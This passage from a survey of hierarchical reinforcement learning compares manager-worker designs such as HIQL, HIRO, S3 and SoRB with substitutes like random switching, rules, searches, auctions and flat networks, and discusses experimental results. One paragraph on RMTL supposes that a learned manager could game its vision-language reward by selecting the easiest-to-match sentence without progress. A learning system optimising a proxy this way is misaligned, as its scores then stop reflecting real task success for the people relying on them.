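Both of HIQL's levels come from V, so there is some reason to see them as one agent working at two distances. If V were exact, a flat policy that followed it would be optimal and the manager would be unnecessary. HIQL uses two levels to get better decisions from one imperfect set of estimates.

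However, V only takes a goal as input and returns a number, whether the goal is the north door or the south door. The manager is the only component that sets a goal for another. The worker receives the subgoal but not the final goal, so if an engineer replaced the subgoal with a door in the wrong direction, the worker would head for that door. The manager and worker can therefore use the same V and still have different goals.

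HIQL therefore has one goal-setter, the manager, and one shared body of knowledge, V. Their separation matters for the claim about an integrated agent. V holds most of the system's knowledge about getting from place to place, but it isn't the top level. The program could delete V after training, since the manager and worker can run without it.

The manager can also learn without information about actions. Park and colleagues removed the actions from three quarters of the recordings, which left only the worker with less to learn from. In a large ant maze, the success rate stayed at 88% to 89%. In an even larger maze it fell from 53% to 38%, so what the worker learns from actions does matter.

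### Choosing subgoals with predictable results

Changes in the worker during training remain a problem. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) calls this a core challenge for training the levels together and notes that many modern methods train each level separately instead.

In *S3* (Stable Subgoal Selection), Srivastava and Jerath (2026) keep training both levels at once but change the manager's reward to favour subgoals with predictable results. An extra network learns from experience where the robot is likely to be c steps after the manager sets a given target, and it can represent several distinct outcomes, each with its own probability. The program then calculates how widely the outcomes are spread.

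For example, a robot may be able to reach both a narrow doorway and a nearby junction, but with a less certain outcome at the doorway. Suppose it gets stuck in front of the doorway half the time and ends up 4 metres further on the other half. If each outcome has a variance of 0.1 around its own average, the total variance is 0.1 + 2² = 4.1. The junction has only one outcome, with a variance of 0.1.

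In their algorithm, the manager's reward for a subgoal is the environment's reward, minus β times the variance for that subgoal, plus β times the variance for the previous one. With β = 0.1 and a previous variance of 1, the variance terms change the reward by −0.41 + 0.10 = −0.31 for the doorway and by −0.01 + 0.10 = +0.09 for the junction.

The manager gets each penalty back at the next decision, so the added reward terms mostly cancel over an episode. Srivastava and Jerath argue that the method therefore leaves the best policy unchanged and only provides earlier feedback. This is slightly at odds with their description of the manager as risk-averse, because if the theory holds exactly, the manager should learn faster but not develop a lasting preference for safe subgoals.

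The table compares S3 with HIRO and with HRAC, an earlier method that limits the manager to targets within the worker's reach. S3 builds on HRAC. The results are success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37% ± 5 | 6% ± 6 | 0% |
| Ant Push | 19% ± 11 | 13% ± 10 | 18% ± 18 |
| Ant Maze | 83% ± 2 | 79% ± 7 | 83% ± 4 |

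The improvement is clear only in Ant Fall, where a badly placed block can make the goal unreachable. Srivastava and Jerath also claim a small advantage in Ant Push, but the uncertainty is far larger than the difference. S3 gave no benefit in the maze, where walking is fairly predictable. HIRO's scores in Ant Fall and Ant Push are much lower than the 66% and 92% its original paper reported for the best policy found within 10 million steps. The size of S3's advantage may therefore depend on the training budget and the set-up.

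S3's manager has more information about the worker than HIRO's, because its reward reflects how reliably the worker carries out each subgoal. That makes the top level somewhat more integrated, which seems to have helped in Ant Fall. But the information comes from a separate prediction network that has no goals and doesn't direct anything.

### Where the top level's goal comes from

In HAC and HIQL, the top level receives its goal as an input. HAC's top level gets a goal state from the task at the start of each episode. When Park and colleagues tested HIQL, they gave its manager goals such as a position in a maze or the state of a kitchen in which four jobs were complete.

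HIRO's manager receives the goal's coordinates and is rewarded for getting closer to them. Director's manager doesn't receive the coordinates in the ant mazes, so it has to discover the goal from the environment's reward, which it gets only while the robot is touching the right object.

Some of the manager's aims also come from calculations inside the program. Director computes a bonus for unfamiliar states, and S3 computes a penalty for unpredictable results. The designers wrote both formulas and gave them low weights so that the environment's reward would dominate.

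HAC's highest level is at the top only because its goal comes from the task, which isn't a component of the system. In S3's set-up, each episode begins with a goal drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The designers decided which goals could come up, but nothing in the running program chooses among them.

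## Replacing the manager with chance, a rule, a search or an auction

The managers described so far get their final goal from outside but choose the subgoals toward it. Researchers can test how much that choice matters by replacing the manager with something simpler, such as a random draw or a fixed rule, and comparing the results.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, did this with HIRO, a goal-conditioned program that four of them had published a year earlier. They gave a simulated four-legged robot four tasks: walking around a U-shaped corridor, pushing a large block aside to reach a target, and pushing a small block to a target with and without a maze. They trained each program for 10 million steps and averaged the results over five runs. The hierarchical programs, including HIRO and one based on options, could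 perform well, while flat programs made almost no progress.

### Four possible explanations

The tasks are fully observed, so the best behaviour doesn't require levels and the advantage must come from how the programs learn. Nachum and colleagues considered four explanations:

- The manager makes fewer decisions, so information about the reward reaches its early decisions sooner.
- The manager's random choices last for several steps, so the robot explores more ground.
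- The manager's actions are easier to evaluate. The value of "go two metres east" is easier to learn than the value of a small force on one joint.
- Random variation in the manager's actions is more useful. A random destination takes the robot somewhere, while random forces on its joints mostly don't.

An agent that chooses at random can travel much farther if it keeps each choice for longer. Suppose a robot takes 100 one-unit steps. If it picks left or right at random before every step, it typically ends about 10 units from where it started. If it picks a direction only once every 10 steps, it typically ends about 32 units away.

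HIRO's manager normally sets a goal every 10 steps. This interval affects both the manager's training data and how long goals last while the robot gathers experience, so Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Training the manager on decisions that covered more than one step was crucial in the corridor and for pushing the large block aside, but longer decisions were not consistently better. While the robot gathered experience, longer-lasting goals seemed to help in three tasks and made no difference in the corridor. Even with a new goal at every step, HIRO often made some progress, so the length of its decisions explains only part of its advantage.

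The next experiment trained a flat "shadow" policy alongside HIRO. Each batch of its training data was 30% HIRO's experience and 70% its own. If the manager helped mainly by producing good experience, the shadow policy should have done about as well as HIRO. It did, apart from a slight drop in the corridor, provided that it added up three actual rewards before using an estimate of later ones. A flat policy that added up rewards the same way but lacked HIRO's experience had failed, so the shadow policy's success depended on that experience.

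### Letting chance decide

The shadow program still relied on a manager to gather some of its data. Nachum and colleagues therefore built two programs with no manager at all:

- Switching Ensemble has five flat policies, which all learn from the environment's reward. Every few steps, the program picks one of the five at random to control the robot.
- Explore and Exploit has two flat policies. One learns to earn the environment's reward, and the other learns to reach randomly drawn positions. Every few steps, the program picks the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

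Each program performed about as well as the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. The exceptions were pushing the large block aside, where Switching Ensemble did worse, and pushing the small block through a maze, where Explore and Exploit did worse. Both programs almost always did better if the chosen policy kept control for more than one step. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration, and that Switching Ensemble's success shows an explicit higher-level policy was not necessary there.

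Switching Ensemble could use a simple random draw partly because each policy it chose from learns the whole task from the environment's reward. HIRO's worker learns only to reach subgoals, so it depends on the manager for everything else about the task. In effect, each of Switching Ensemble's five policies does what HIRO's manager and worker do together. Switching Ensemble is therefore good evidence that no separate component has to direct the others, but not that a program can do without any component that learns from the full reward.

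Nachum and colleagues don't explain the two failures. Perhaps five policies seeking the same reward all push the large block the wrong way, while a policy that walks to random places sometimes approaches it from a better side. Whatever the reason, the failures mean that a designer would have to find out which substitute suits which task, whereas HIRO did well with one design.

Neither program divides control of the robot, because one policy chooses all the actions until the next draw. Each program also has only one reward for the task. The second policy in Explore and Exploit has its own reward for reaching positions, but that policy's purpose is to gather useful experience for the first.

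Nachum and colleagues also merged each program's separate networks into one network with several outputs. Performance was consistently worse, especially for HIRO and for Explore and Exploit. Using separate networks therefore helped even when none of them directed the others.

### How far the result extends

Nachum and colleagues studied only a few designs and tasks and did not test whether a hierarchy helps a program transfer what it has learned to a new task. Their experiments also provide little evidence about planning and interpretability (how well people can understand what the program has learned), which Klissarov and colleagues list as further benefits of hierarchy.

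Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) have since found some support for the finding about exploration in a very different task, the complicated dungeon game *NetHack*. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, they trained a program whose upper level sets how much weight the lower level gives to each of several predefined rewards. They too found that the hierarchy helped through more exploration rather than long-term reasoning.

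If the benefit is mainly exploration, a program might do better to loosen the hierarchy once it has explored enough. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives some support for this. It argues that committing to long subtasks can limit what a program learns and how well it performs afterwards, and reports gains from relaxing that commitment.

### A rule for switching subtasks

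Unlike a random draw, a rule can respond to the state of the world. Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, compared a rule with a learned manager on a simulated robot arm that has 40 steps to pick up a cube. The arm's reward comes from a vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. With a single sentence describing the finished task, the score barely changed for much of an attempt, so the researchers wrote three sentences, for approaching the cube, aligning the gripper and grasping.

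At first, a fixed rule selects the sentence based on the distance between the gripper and the cube. It selects "approach" beyond 15 centimetres, "align" between 4 and 15, and "grasp" within 4. The worker trains with this rule for 560,000 steps. A small network then replaces the rule and selects a sentence every three steps. This manager begins as an approximate copy of the rule and improves by trial and error, with a penalty for straying too far from the rule's choices.

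Across 1,000 test episodes, the arm succeeded about 98% of the time with the learned manager and 94% with the rule. The worker without a hierarchy succeeded 89% of the time, and a program trained with one sentence never succeeded. Splitting the reward into stages therefore made far more difference than the method of switching between them.

It is unclear how much the learned manager improved on the rule. Ateş and colleagues give the rule's success rate as 94% in their results but 84% in their discussion. If 84% is correct, the rule did worse than having no hierarchy, and replacing it with the learned manager raised the success rate by 14 percentage points rather than 4. They also say that the rule and the learned manager were tested with the same worker, but the worker continued to learn alongside the manager in the second stage. If they tested that later worker, it had already adapted to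 the learned manager.

The manager made the same choice as the rule in 73% of its decisions, so two distance thresholds could reproduce most of its choices. The manager is also a very small network. Ateş and colleagues report about 2,000 parameters, although the layers they list add up to about 20,000.

The sentence this manager selects determines the worker's reward, and the manager's score is the sum of those rewards. The manager could therefore score well by selecting whichever sentence is easiest to match, even if the arm makes no progress. The penalty for departing from the rule probably limits this, as does a bonus for lifting the cube. Because of that penalty, the rule still has some influence after the manager replaces it.

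The people who wrote the rule divided the task into three stages and chose the distances, and the learned manager started from both choices. The experiment shows that a learned manager can improve on a good rule, but not that it could have found the stages itself. In both versions, one arm carries out one subtask at a time, and the same vision-language model scores every subtask.

### A language model that teaches once

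*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) replaced a large language model with a much smaller manager. The program plays TextCraft, a text-only game based on *Minecraft*, in which the player has to gather materials and combine them in the right order. To make a birch trapdoor, for example, the player collects birch logs, turns them into planks and combines six of them.

The language model reads 50 example games and writes a short piece of code that splits any example into subgoals. For the trapdoor, the subgoals are one log, six planks and one trapdoor. The language model has no role after that. A manager and a worker, with about 11 million parameters in total, first imitate the examples and then practise in a model of the game. During practice, the manager learns which subgoals the worker can complete.

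SCOPE made the requested item in 56% of games. ADaPT, an earlier program that consults a language model throughout the game, succeeded in 52% with GPT-3.5 and took 164 seconds per game, compared with 3 seconds for SCOPE. With GPT-4o, ADaPT reached 58%. Both language models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from this comparison. But it does show that a small manager can take over a language model's planning in a narrow game after learning from it once.

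Lu and colleagues also tested what happens without an adapting manager or with worse subgoals:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written subgoals, adapting manager | 58% |
| Language model's subgoals, adapting manager | 56% |
| No subgoals | 28% |
| Fixed sequence of subgoals | 24% |
| Language model's subgoals with a quarter of item names swapped | 9% |

The fixed sequence came from successful examples, so a perfect worker could have followed it to the end. But small failure rates add up. If a worker completes each subgoal 90% of the time, it completes five in a row only 59% of the time. A fixed sequence also has no way to recover from a missed subgoal, while the trained manager learns to propose easier ones. (A table in the paper describes the 24% version slightly differently, as a manager that skipped its practice stage. In either case, nothing adapted to the worker's mistakes.)

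The fixed sequence performed worst of the substitutes tested here, and slightly worse than having no subgoals. This is evidence for a manager that responds to what the worker does, but weaker evidence for a learned manager, because Lu and colleagues did not test a rule that repeats a missed subgoal or a search that replans from the current inventory. A search could probably do much of what the manager does in this game, because the researchers produced their training examples by laying out the recipes as a tree, working out the best order of steps from it, and then adding random mistakes.

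The language model in SCOPE resembles a designer, because it shaped the subgoals but isn't part of the running program. The requested item also comes from outside the program, and the manager and worker take turns acting on a single inventory.

### Finding subgoals with a shortest-path search

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, used a search as what they call a "fixed, high-level policy". Their program, SoRB, first trains a goal-conditioned worker that gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. As in HIQL, the value function therefore estimates distances, and the program uses these to build a map:

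1. It takes a set of past observations from its stored experience, usually 1,000. Each one becomes a point on the map.
2. It connects two points if the estimated distance between them is below a limit, which was 3 steps in the experiments.
3. It adds the current state and the goal to the map, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest path between them.
4. The worker heads for the first point on the path, or straight for the goal if that is closer.

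In simple two-dimensional mazes, the worker alone could reach nearby goals but not distant ones. With the search, the same worker reached goals more than 100 steps away. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested SoRB in simulated houses, where it received only images of its surroundings and the goal. It reached about 90% of goals even at a distance of 20 steps, while the success rates of all four earlier methods fell quickly with distance. The researchers had run over 1,000 experiments to tune those methods, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

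Errors in the value function lead to errors in the search. Suppose the correct route takes 8 steps, in four legs of 2 steps each. If the value function wrongly puts a point behind a wall at 1 step from the robot and 2 steps from the goal, the search finds a 3-step route and sends the robot into the wall. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an error a "wormhole". To reduce wormholes, they trained three value functions and combined their estimates. If one estimates 1 step and the other two estimate 15, the average is about 10, which is above the limit, so the false connection disappears from the map. This raised the success rate by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

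The distance limit also needs careful tuning. Setting it too low leaves gaps in the map, so the search may find no route, while too high a limit makes wormholes more likely.

This top level works mostly because of its distance estimates. Eysenbach and colleagues compared SoRB with an earlier program that also searches a map of past observations but learns the distances differently. Giving SoRB the other program's worker made no difference, but SoRB's distances better predicted which points the worker could reach. The search algorithm is a textbook method that works on any map.

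They then trained SoRB in 100 houses and tested it in 22 new ones, building each new map from 1,000 random observations of the house. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the search, the figures were below 20% and close to zero. The search therefore worked in a new house without retraining once it had a map of that house.

SoRB's top level can only send the worker to places in its stored observations, and it can only minimise the number of steps to a given goal, whereas HIRO's learned manager can learn from any reward. The same value functions supply the map's distances and guide the worker's actions, so the program's knowledge remains in one place even though its top level is a simple algorithm. The robot also follows one route at a time.

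### Auctioning control

In an auction, no component chooses for the others. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) divides a program into components that each do one thing, such as moving left or running a particular option. At every decision, each component bids based on the current state, and the highest bidder acts.

The winner pays the second-highest bid, so a component can never do better than by bidding exactly what winning is worth to it. Suppose winning is worth 5. If the best rival bid is 3, any bid above 3 wins at a price of 3, so bidding 4 instead of 5 saves nothing. If the best rival bid is 6, the component would have to pay 6 to win, a loss of 1.

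After acting, the winner in effect sells the new state to the next winner. Its profit is

profit = r + γb′ − p

Here r is the environment's reward, b′ is the highest bid in the next state and p is the price the winner paid. Chang and colleagues prove that if every component bids the correct Q-value of its own action, the bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no component can gain by changing its bid alone. The highest bid then belongs to the best action, so the group behaves optimally even though each component only maximises its own profit.

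In the column of three squares from the start of this report, moving down from the lowest square earns a reward of 1, so the component for moving down bids 1 there. With γ = 0.9, the expected return from the next sale is 0.9 × 1 in the middle square, so the component bids 0.9 there, and in the top square it bids 0.81. Q-learning finds the same values, but here they spread through payments.

### Bubbles and clones

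This form of the auction is flawed because the previous winner's profit depends on the highest bid, while the new winner pays only the second-highest. If a component bids 100 and the next-highest bid is 0, the component pays nothing, yet the previous action appears to have earned 100γ. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

The auction can also have bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the worse action wins every time.

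To prevent both problems, Chang and colleagues gave every component a clone. At the intended equilibrium, a component and its clone bid the same amount, so the two highest bids are equal and the winner pays what it bid. Clones also make overbidding risky, because a clone may bid almost as much and drive up the price.

Clones alone were not enough in practice, because the bids vary randomly during training. Chang and colleagues tested the auction on a chain of states with a reward only at the right-hand end. When the previous winner's profit depended on the highest bid, the component for moving left outbid the one for moving right, even with clones. The best version used clones and gave the previous winner the second-highest bid, which was exactly what the next winner paid.

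Chang and colleagues then compared the auction with a learned manager in a grid with two rooms. Both chose among the same three ready-made options: opening a red door, going to a green goal and going to a blue goal. At first only the green goal gave a reward, and later only the blue one did. The auction learned the first task faster and adapted to the second much faster. More of the manager's network parameters changed, and by larger amounts, which Chang and colleagues take as a sign that its knowledge was more entangled. They ran this comparison only three times and describe their explanation as suggestive. Still, the simpler top level did better here than a learned manager at transfer, which the 2019 study had not tested.

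### What an auction leaves in one place

An auction picks the component with the highest estimated Q-value, as the top level does in the options framework. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) makes the same connection for a related design, in which bidders have an incentive at equilibrium to bid the value function. In an auction, separate bidders hold the estimates instead of one network, which divides the part of the options design that looked most integrated.

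But the division is incomplete. Every bidder receives the full state, and all the money in the system ultimately comes from the environment's reward. A single procedure also has to collect and compare the bids. It needs no information about the task, so as a top level it is as simple as the random draw in Switching Ensemble.

This simplicity comes with a weaker guarantee. The proof shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning will reach it, and Chang and colleagues say that how such groups learn remains an open problem. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) points out two further assumptions, that bidders care only about the immediate sale and that every bidder has an exact clone. It sets out to test how well an auction works with a mix of different language models, which may not have exact clones. In another recent design, *Economy of Minds* (2026),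 the winner pays its own bid to the component that acted before it, so the proof by Chang and colleagues, which relies on the second-price rule, doesn't carry over directly.

The single reward isn't essential either. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) lets policies with different objectives bid for control of one machine. The key quantity is a policy's control gain, which is roughly how much worse its objective would fare if another policy took control. In the paper's example of a cat feeder, this gain is low when all the cats are crowded into one corner, because every policy would move the feeder in much the same direction.

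If only the winner pays, the policy with the largest gain wins at equilibrium, provided that its lead is large enough. If all the bidders pay, and there are at least three of them, it wins with probability

1 − G₂ / (2G₁)

where G₁ is the largest gain and G₂ the second-largest. With gains of 10 and 6, that is 70%. Making the losers pay therefore sometimes gives control to the less urgent objective.

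The parcel robot could use such an auction to decide between delivering a parcel and charging its battery, without one reward that covers both. Only one policy could control the wheels at a time, and the bids would need a common scale. Someone would still have to decide how much delay is as bad as an empty battery, but that decision would move from the reward to the bidding rules.

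## One network doing the work of several levels

The programs that replaced a manager with a random draw, a rule, a search or an auction all kept a separate step for picking what happens next, but a single network that chooses every basic action has no such step. Two decades ago, psychologists argued about whether such a network could explain human routines. A recent flat program matches or beats a manager and worker on many simulated robot tasks.

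### Making coffee without a plan

The dispute goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that everyday routines can't be simple chains in which each action triggers the next, because the same action is followed by different ones in different tasks. Someone who has just stirred a hot drink might reach for the sugar, reach for the cream, or put the spoon down and drink. Lashley concluded that the person must also have some representation of the whole sequence.

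Later models built this representation as a hierarchy. In Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice's 2000 model of coffee making, the lowest units stand for simple actions such as picking something up, and higher units stand for larger parts of the task, such as adding sugar. "Goal nodes" control when activation flows from one level to the next. This is much like a manager and a worker, except that Cooper and Shallice wrote the hierarchy by hand.

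Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, used one recurrent network with 50 internal units instead. At each step, its input x lists features of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding. Its output is one of 19 actions, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". The internal units h also receive their own values from the previous step:

hₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁)

W₁ and W₂ contain the learned connection strengths, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The network carries information from earlier steps only through the second term.

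The network learned by imitation, without reward. Its examples were four versions of making coffee (with sugar from a packet or a bowl, before or after the cream) and two of making tea. One coffee sequence takes 37 steps and one tea sequence takes 20. At each step the network output an action, and training adjusted its connections to bring that output closer to the correct action.

Botvinick and Plaut then let the network choose its own actions in 300 test runs, while a simulated workspace updated the objects after each action. Every run matched one of the six training sequences exactly. In 200 runs, an extra input specified the drink only at the first step, so the network had to carry that information through the rest of the task. In the other 100 runs, without this cue, the network made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

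The network couldn't have done this from its current input alone. In one coffee sequence, the input is brown liquid in view and the spoon in hand at four steps, where the correct actions are to stir, look at the sugar, stir again and look at the cream. The same input occurs twice in a tea sequence, where the correct actions are to stir and to put the spoon down.

To find out how the network kept track, Botvinick and Plaut compared its internal values while it added sugar to coffee and to tea. The steps are identical, so the values followed almost the same path, but with a slight shift between the two drinks that they call "shading". The same 50 units hold both the current step and the wider task, and none of them sets a goal for the others.

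Shading also helps with routines that vary. Suppose a waiter has three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. A strict hierarchy could have one unit for adding sugar, which can't vary with the customer, or a separate unit for each version, which wouldn't capture how much the versions have in common. When Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on all three orders, it made each one without errors and used very similar internal values for the steps they share.

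They also added random noise to the recurrent connections. The network then made mistakes like those of distracted people and of patients with apraxia, a disorder that affects skilled actions. The model led to a new prediction about how errors depend on when an interruption occurs within a subtask. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed it in an experiment where people repeatedly made coffee with frequent interruptions.

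### Do routines need explicit goals?

Cooper and Shallice (2006) compare the network with their own model in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They present further simulations that they say reveal theoretical and empirical problems with the network, and conclude that explicit, hierarchically organised goals do play a causal role in behaviour.

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that their critics had mistaken superficial details of one program for basic flaws and underestimated what recurrent networks can compute. Cooper and Shallice (2006) rejected that defence in a further reply. They had concerns about several of the changes Botvinick and Plaut had made to the network in response, and pointed out that nobody had examined how those changes might interact.

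A flaw in one small network is weak evidence about recurrent networks in general, so the objection about goals is more interesting. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that the coffee network learns implausibly and can't account for goal-directed human behaviour. It proposes a reinforcement learning model with two networks. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted their routines quite readily to changed circumstances and chose actions based on more than which steps usually occur together.

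Suppose someone else has already put sugar in the tea. A person who wants one spoonful will skip that step. The coffee network has no representation of the finished drink to check against, so it might add sugar again. Its training included 267 single-step examples, one for every physically possible arrangement of the objects, but these listed all the plausible actions in each arrangement without indicating which would help to finish the drink.

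The network therefore shows that a fixed routine with several levels of structure doesn't require several levels of control. It is much weaker evidence about behaviour that has to adapt. The researchers also decided which sequences were correct, so most of what goals normally determine was settled before training began.

### Training a flat policy with nearby subgoals

A flat network can have an explicit goal if it receives one as an input. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) developed SAW, a flat program of this kind. They began by asking why HIQL, the two-level program that gets its manager and worker from one value function, performs so well.

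HIQL learns from fixed recordings and never explores, so its advantage can't come from better exploration, which explained most of HIRO's. It also can't come from adding up several actual rewards before using an estimate, because HIQL's value function learns from one step at a time.

Another possible explanation, which Park and colleagues gave for HIQL, is that good and bad actions are easier to tell apart when the target is near. Zhou and Kao tested this by training a flat policy with a manager's subgoals, giving more weight to recorded actions that helped the robot towards the subgoal. In the large ant maze, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for a similar flat policy without subgoals and 90% for HIQL. Clearer comparisons between actions therefore accounted for about half of HIQL's advantage over the policy without subgoals.

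The rest seems to come from the recordings. Suppose a recorded robot wandered from the entrance of a building to the kitchen. Most of its actions were reasonable ways to reach the place where it was ten steps later, but far fewer were good ways to reach an office on the third floor. A worker that trains only on nearby targets from the same recording therefore has many more good examples to copy. The policy in the test above didn't get this benefit, because its subgoals came from a manager and the recorded actions were less suitable for reaching them.

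SAW gives a flat policy both advantages. Its training has three stages:

1. The program learns a value function V(s, g) of the kind HIQL uses.
2. It trains a teacher, a policy for reaching states that come soon afterwards in the same recording. The teacher does the same job as HIQL's worker.
3. It trains the flat policy for all goals, near and far, partly by imitating the teacher.

In the third stage, the program draws a state s, a recorded action a, a state w from a little later in the same recording, and a final goal g. If π is the flat policy and π′ the teacher, it raises the average of

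e^(αA(s, a, g)) · log π(a | s, g) − e^(βA(s, w, g)) · D[ π(· | s, g), π′(· | s, w) ]

The first part makes recorded actions more likely if they were good for the final goal, as measured by A(s, a, g). The second part moves the flat policy closer to what the teacher would do if its target were w. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as they become more different. A(s, w, g) is the progress towards g from reaching w, measured in the same way as for HIQL's manager. The constants α and β determine how strongly the program favours good examples.

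Suppose the robot is at a junction. In one recording it went north and got 9 steps closer to the goal, and in another it went east and ended up 4 steps further away. At β = 0.2, the northern example counts about 13 times as much as the eastern one. If north and east are the only two directions, and the teacher goes north with probability 0.9 for the northern target and 0.1 for the eastern one, the second part of the formula alone would bring the flat policy to about 87% north, compared with 50% under equal weights. The flat policy learns to go north from the junction when its final goal is g, without ever receiving w as an input.

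When the goal is far away, all actions have nearly the same estimated value, so the first part gives little guidance and the teacher has more influence.

HIQL uses the same kind of weight to train its manager to produce good subgoals. SAW applies the weight directly to subgoals from the recordings, so it doesn't need a network to produce them. RIS, an earlier flat program, also learned by imitating a policy for nearer subgoals, but it needed a separate network to generate them. Zhou and Kao built a version of RIS that learns from recordings and found that it did significantly worse than SAW.

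### SAW compared with HIQL

The table gives success rates in percent for some of the 20 datasets that Zhou and Kao used. The last column gives the best result among five other flat programs. The figures for HIQL and those five come from an earlier benchmark study.

| Task | HIQL | SAW | Best other flat program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, large maze | 49 | 46 | 24 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12 | 35 | 3 |
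| Ant, large maze | 91 | 90 | 83 |
| Ant, giant maze | 65 | 73 | 16 |
| Moving point, giant maze | 46 | 68 | 68 |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| Robot arm, drawer, window and buttons | 38 | 63 | 51 |
| Ant, large maze, from images | 53 | 82 | 84 |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | 6 | 10 | 47 |
| Robot arm, two cubes, from images | 39 | 40 | 10 |

SAW and HIQL were within three percentage points on ten of the 20 datasets, and SAW was ahead on the other ten. The result for the humanoid in the giant maze is the most striking, because that task can take up to 3,000 steps and is the kind people recommend a manager for.

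One of SAW's larger leads comes partly from tuning. On the single-cube task, it scored 72% to HIQL's 15%, but only after Zhou and Kao changed the settings for learning the value function. With settings like those of the other programs, SAW scored 32%.

The giant ant maze with images is an exception. The best method there was CRL, which is flat and learns by contrasting states that follow from an action with states that don't. It succeeded 47% of the time, far more often than SAW or HIQL. Zhou and Kao found that the value functions of SAW and HIQL did not stabilize during training in this maze. If the value function is wrong, it gives bad weights to subgoals with or without a manager.

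HIQL's manager also has to generate target states, which SAW avoids. The humanoid's state consists of 69 numbers, and a manager that sets target states has to produce all of them in a physically possible combination. HIQL's manager therefore produces a compressed version of the target. When Zhou and Kao had it predict the full state instead, HIQL learned nothing useful. But SAW did worse in the giant mazes when its teacher received compressed targets, so passing instructions between levels was itself a source of trouble there.

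SAW still depends on subgoals during training. A teacher policy acts to reach them, a value function evaluates them, and the designers decide how far ahead they should be. After training, SAW can run without the teacher and the value function. The remaining network takes the state and the final goal and outputs an action, and no component sets a goal for another.

### Extended actions inside a pretrained model

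The success rates don't show whether SAW's network represents subgoals internally. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for such representations in another kind of flat network, an autoregressive model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from everything before it. Large language models do this with text, and the study's models did it with the movements of simulated agents.

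Kobayashi and colleagues used a grid version and a version with the four-legged ant of a task in which agents had to visit coloured places in a particular order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. They trained a model from scratch on recordings of expert agents, which included each agent's observations and actions but not its rewards, task or current subgoal. The model learned to predict the agent's next action and next observation, with the observation given equal or less weight depending on the settings.

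They then tested whether the grid model nevertheless represented the subgoals internally. Each layer of such a model adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the agent's current subgoal from that list. As the agent moved and its destination became clearer, the probe assigned more probability to the correct subgoal. The probe did best when reading from the fourth of the six layers onward.

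A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses this information to choose actions. So Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to change the subgoal from outside. They kept the trained model fixed and trained a small set of numbers U for each subgoal, which changes the residual stream e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue

If the stream had only two numbers, e might be (1, 2). If U adds half of the second number to the first, the stream becomes (2, 2), and all the later layers use the changed values. With the U for a given colour, the model headed for that colour and handled the individual steps itself.

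Switching from one U to the next in the right order got the model to complete longer tasks with new combinations of subgoals, with a high success rate. Intervening near the middle of the network worked best. The probe could still read the subgoal in later layers, but by then it was apparently too late to change it. The second half of the network seems to turn the subgoal into movements. A network with no separate manager can therefore have something like a division into levels inside it.

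People still had to choose each U in that experiment. A second network, the metacontroller, then learns to produce the U's and decide when to switch between them. It learns without subgoal labels, by helping the fixed model predict recorded actions. During this training, it also receives a summary of the entire recording, including what happens later. The metacontroller learned to keep each U active for a period that corresponded to a meaningful piece of behaviour, such as walking to one colour, before switching to another.

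These stretches resemble options, but their stopping condition comes from predicting behaviour rather than from the reward. This avoids the termination update that shortens options in the option-critic.

Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning on new tasks that gave a reward only for completing the full sequence. The learning program chose among the metacontroller's outputs instead of individual movements, and the pretrained model became part of its environment. They report that this "internal RL" beat an earlier hierarchical method and was many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's movements, and that the ordinary method failed in some cases.

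This experiment supports a separate upper level more than the comparison between SAW and HIQL does. The single network already contained the extended actions, but it couldn't efficiently learn a new order for them from a rare reward until the researchers added a component above it to choose among them. However, the test suited hierarchy well because the tasks were built from subgoals and the recorded agents pursued those subgoals one at a time, so the data already had this structure. Much larger models trained on ordinary text might not divide their behaviour so neatly.

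### One language model as planner and executor

The metacontroller and the pretrained model are separate networks, but *CoDA* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model for both roles in turn. The model answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and the hard questions require several searches that build on each other.

The model switches roles as follows:

1. As the planner, it reads the question and writes a subtask, such as finding the company that produced a certain film.
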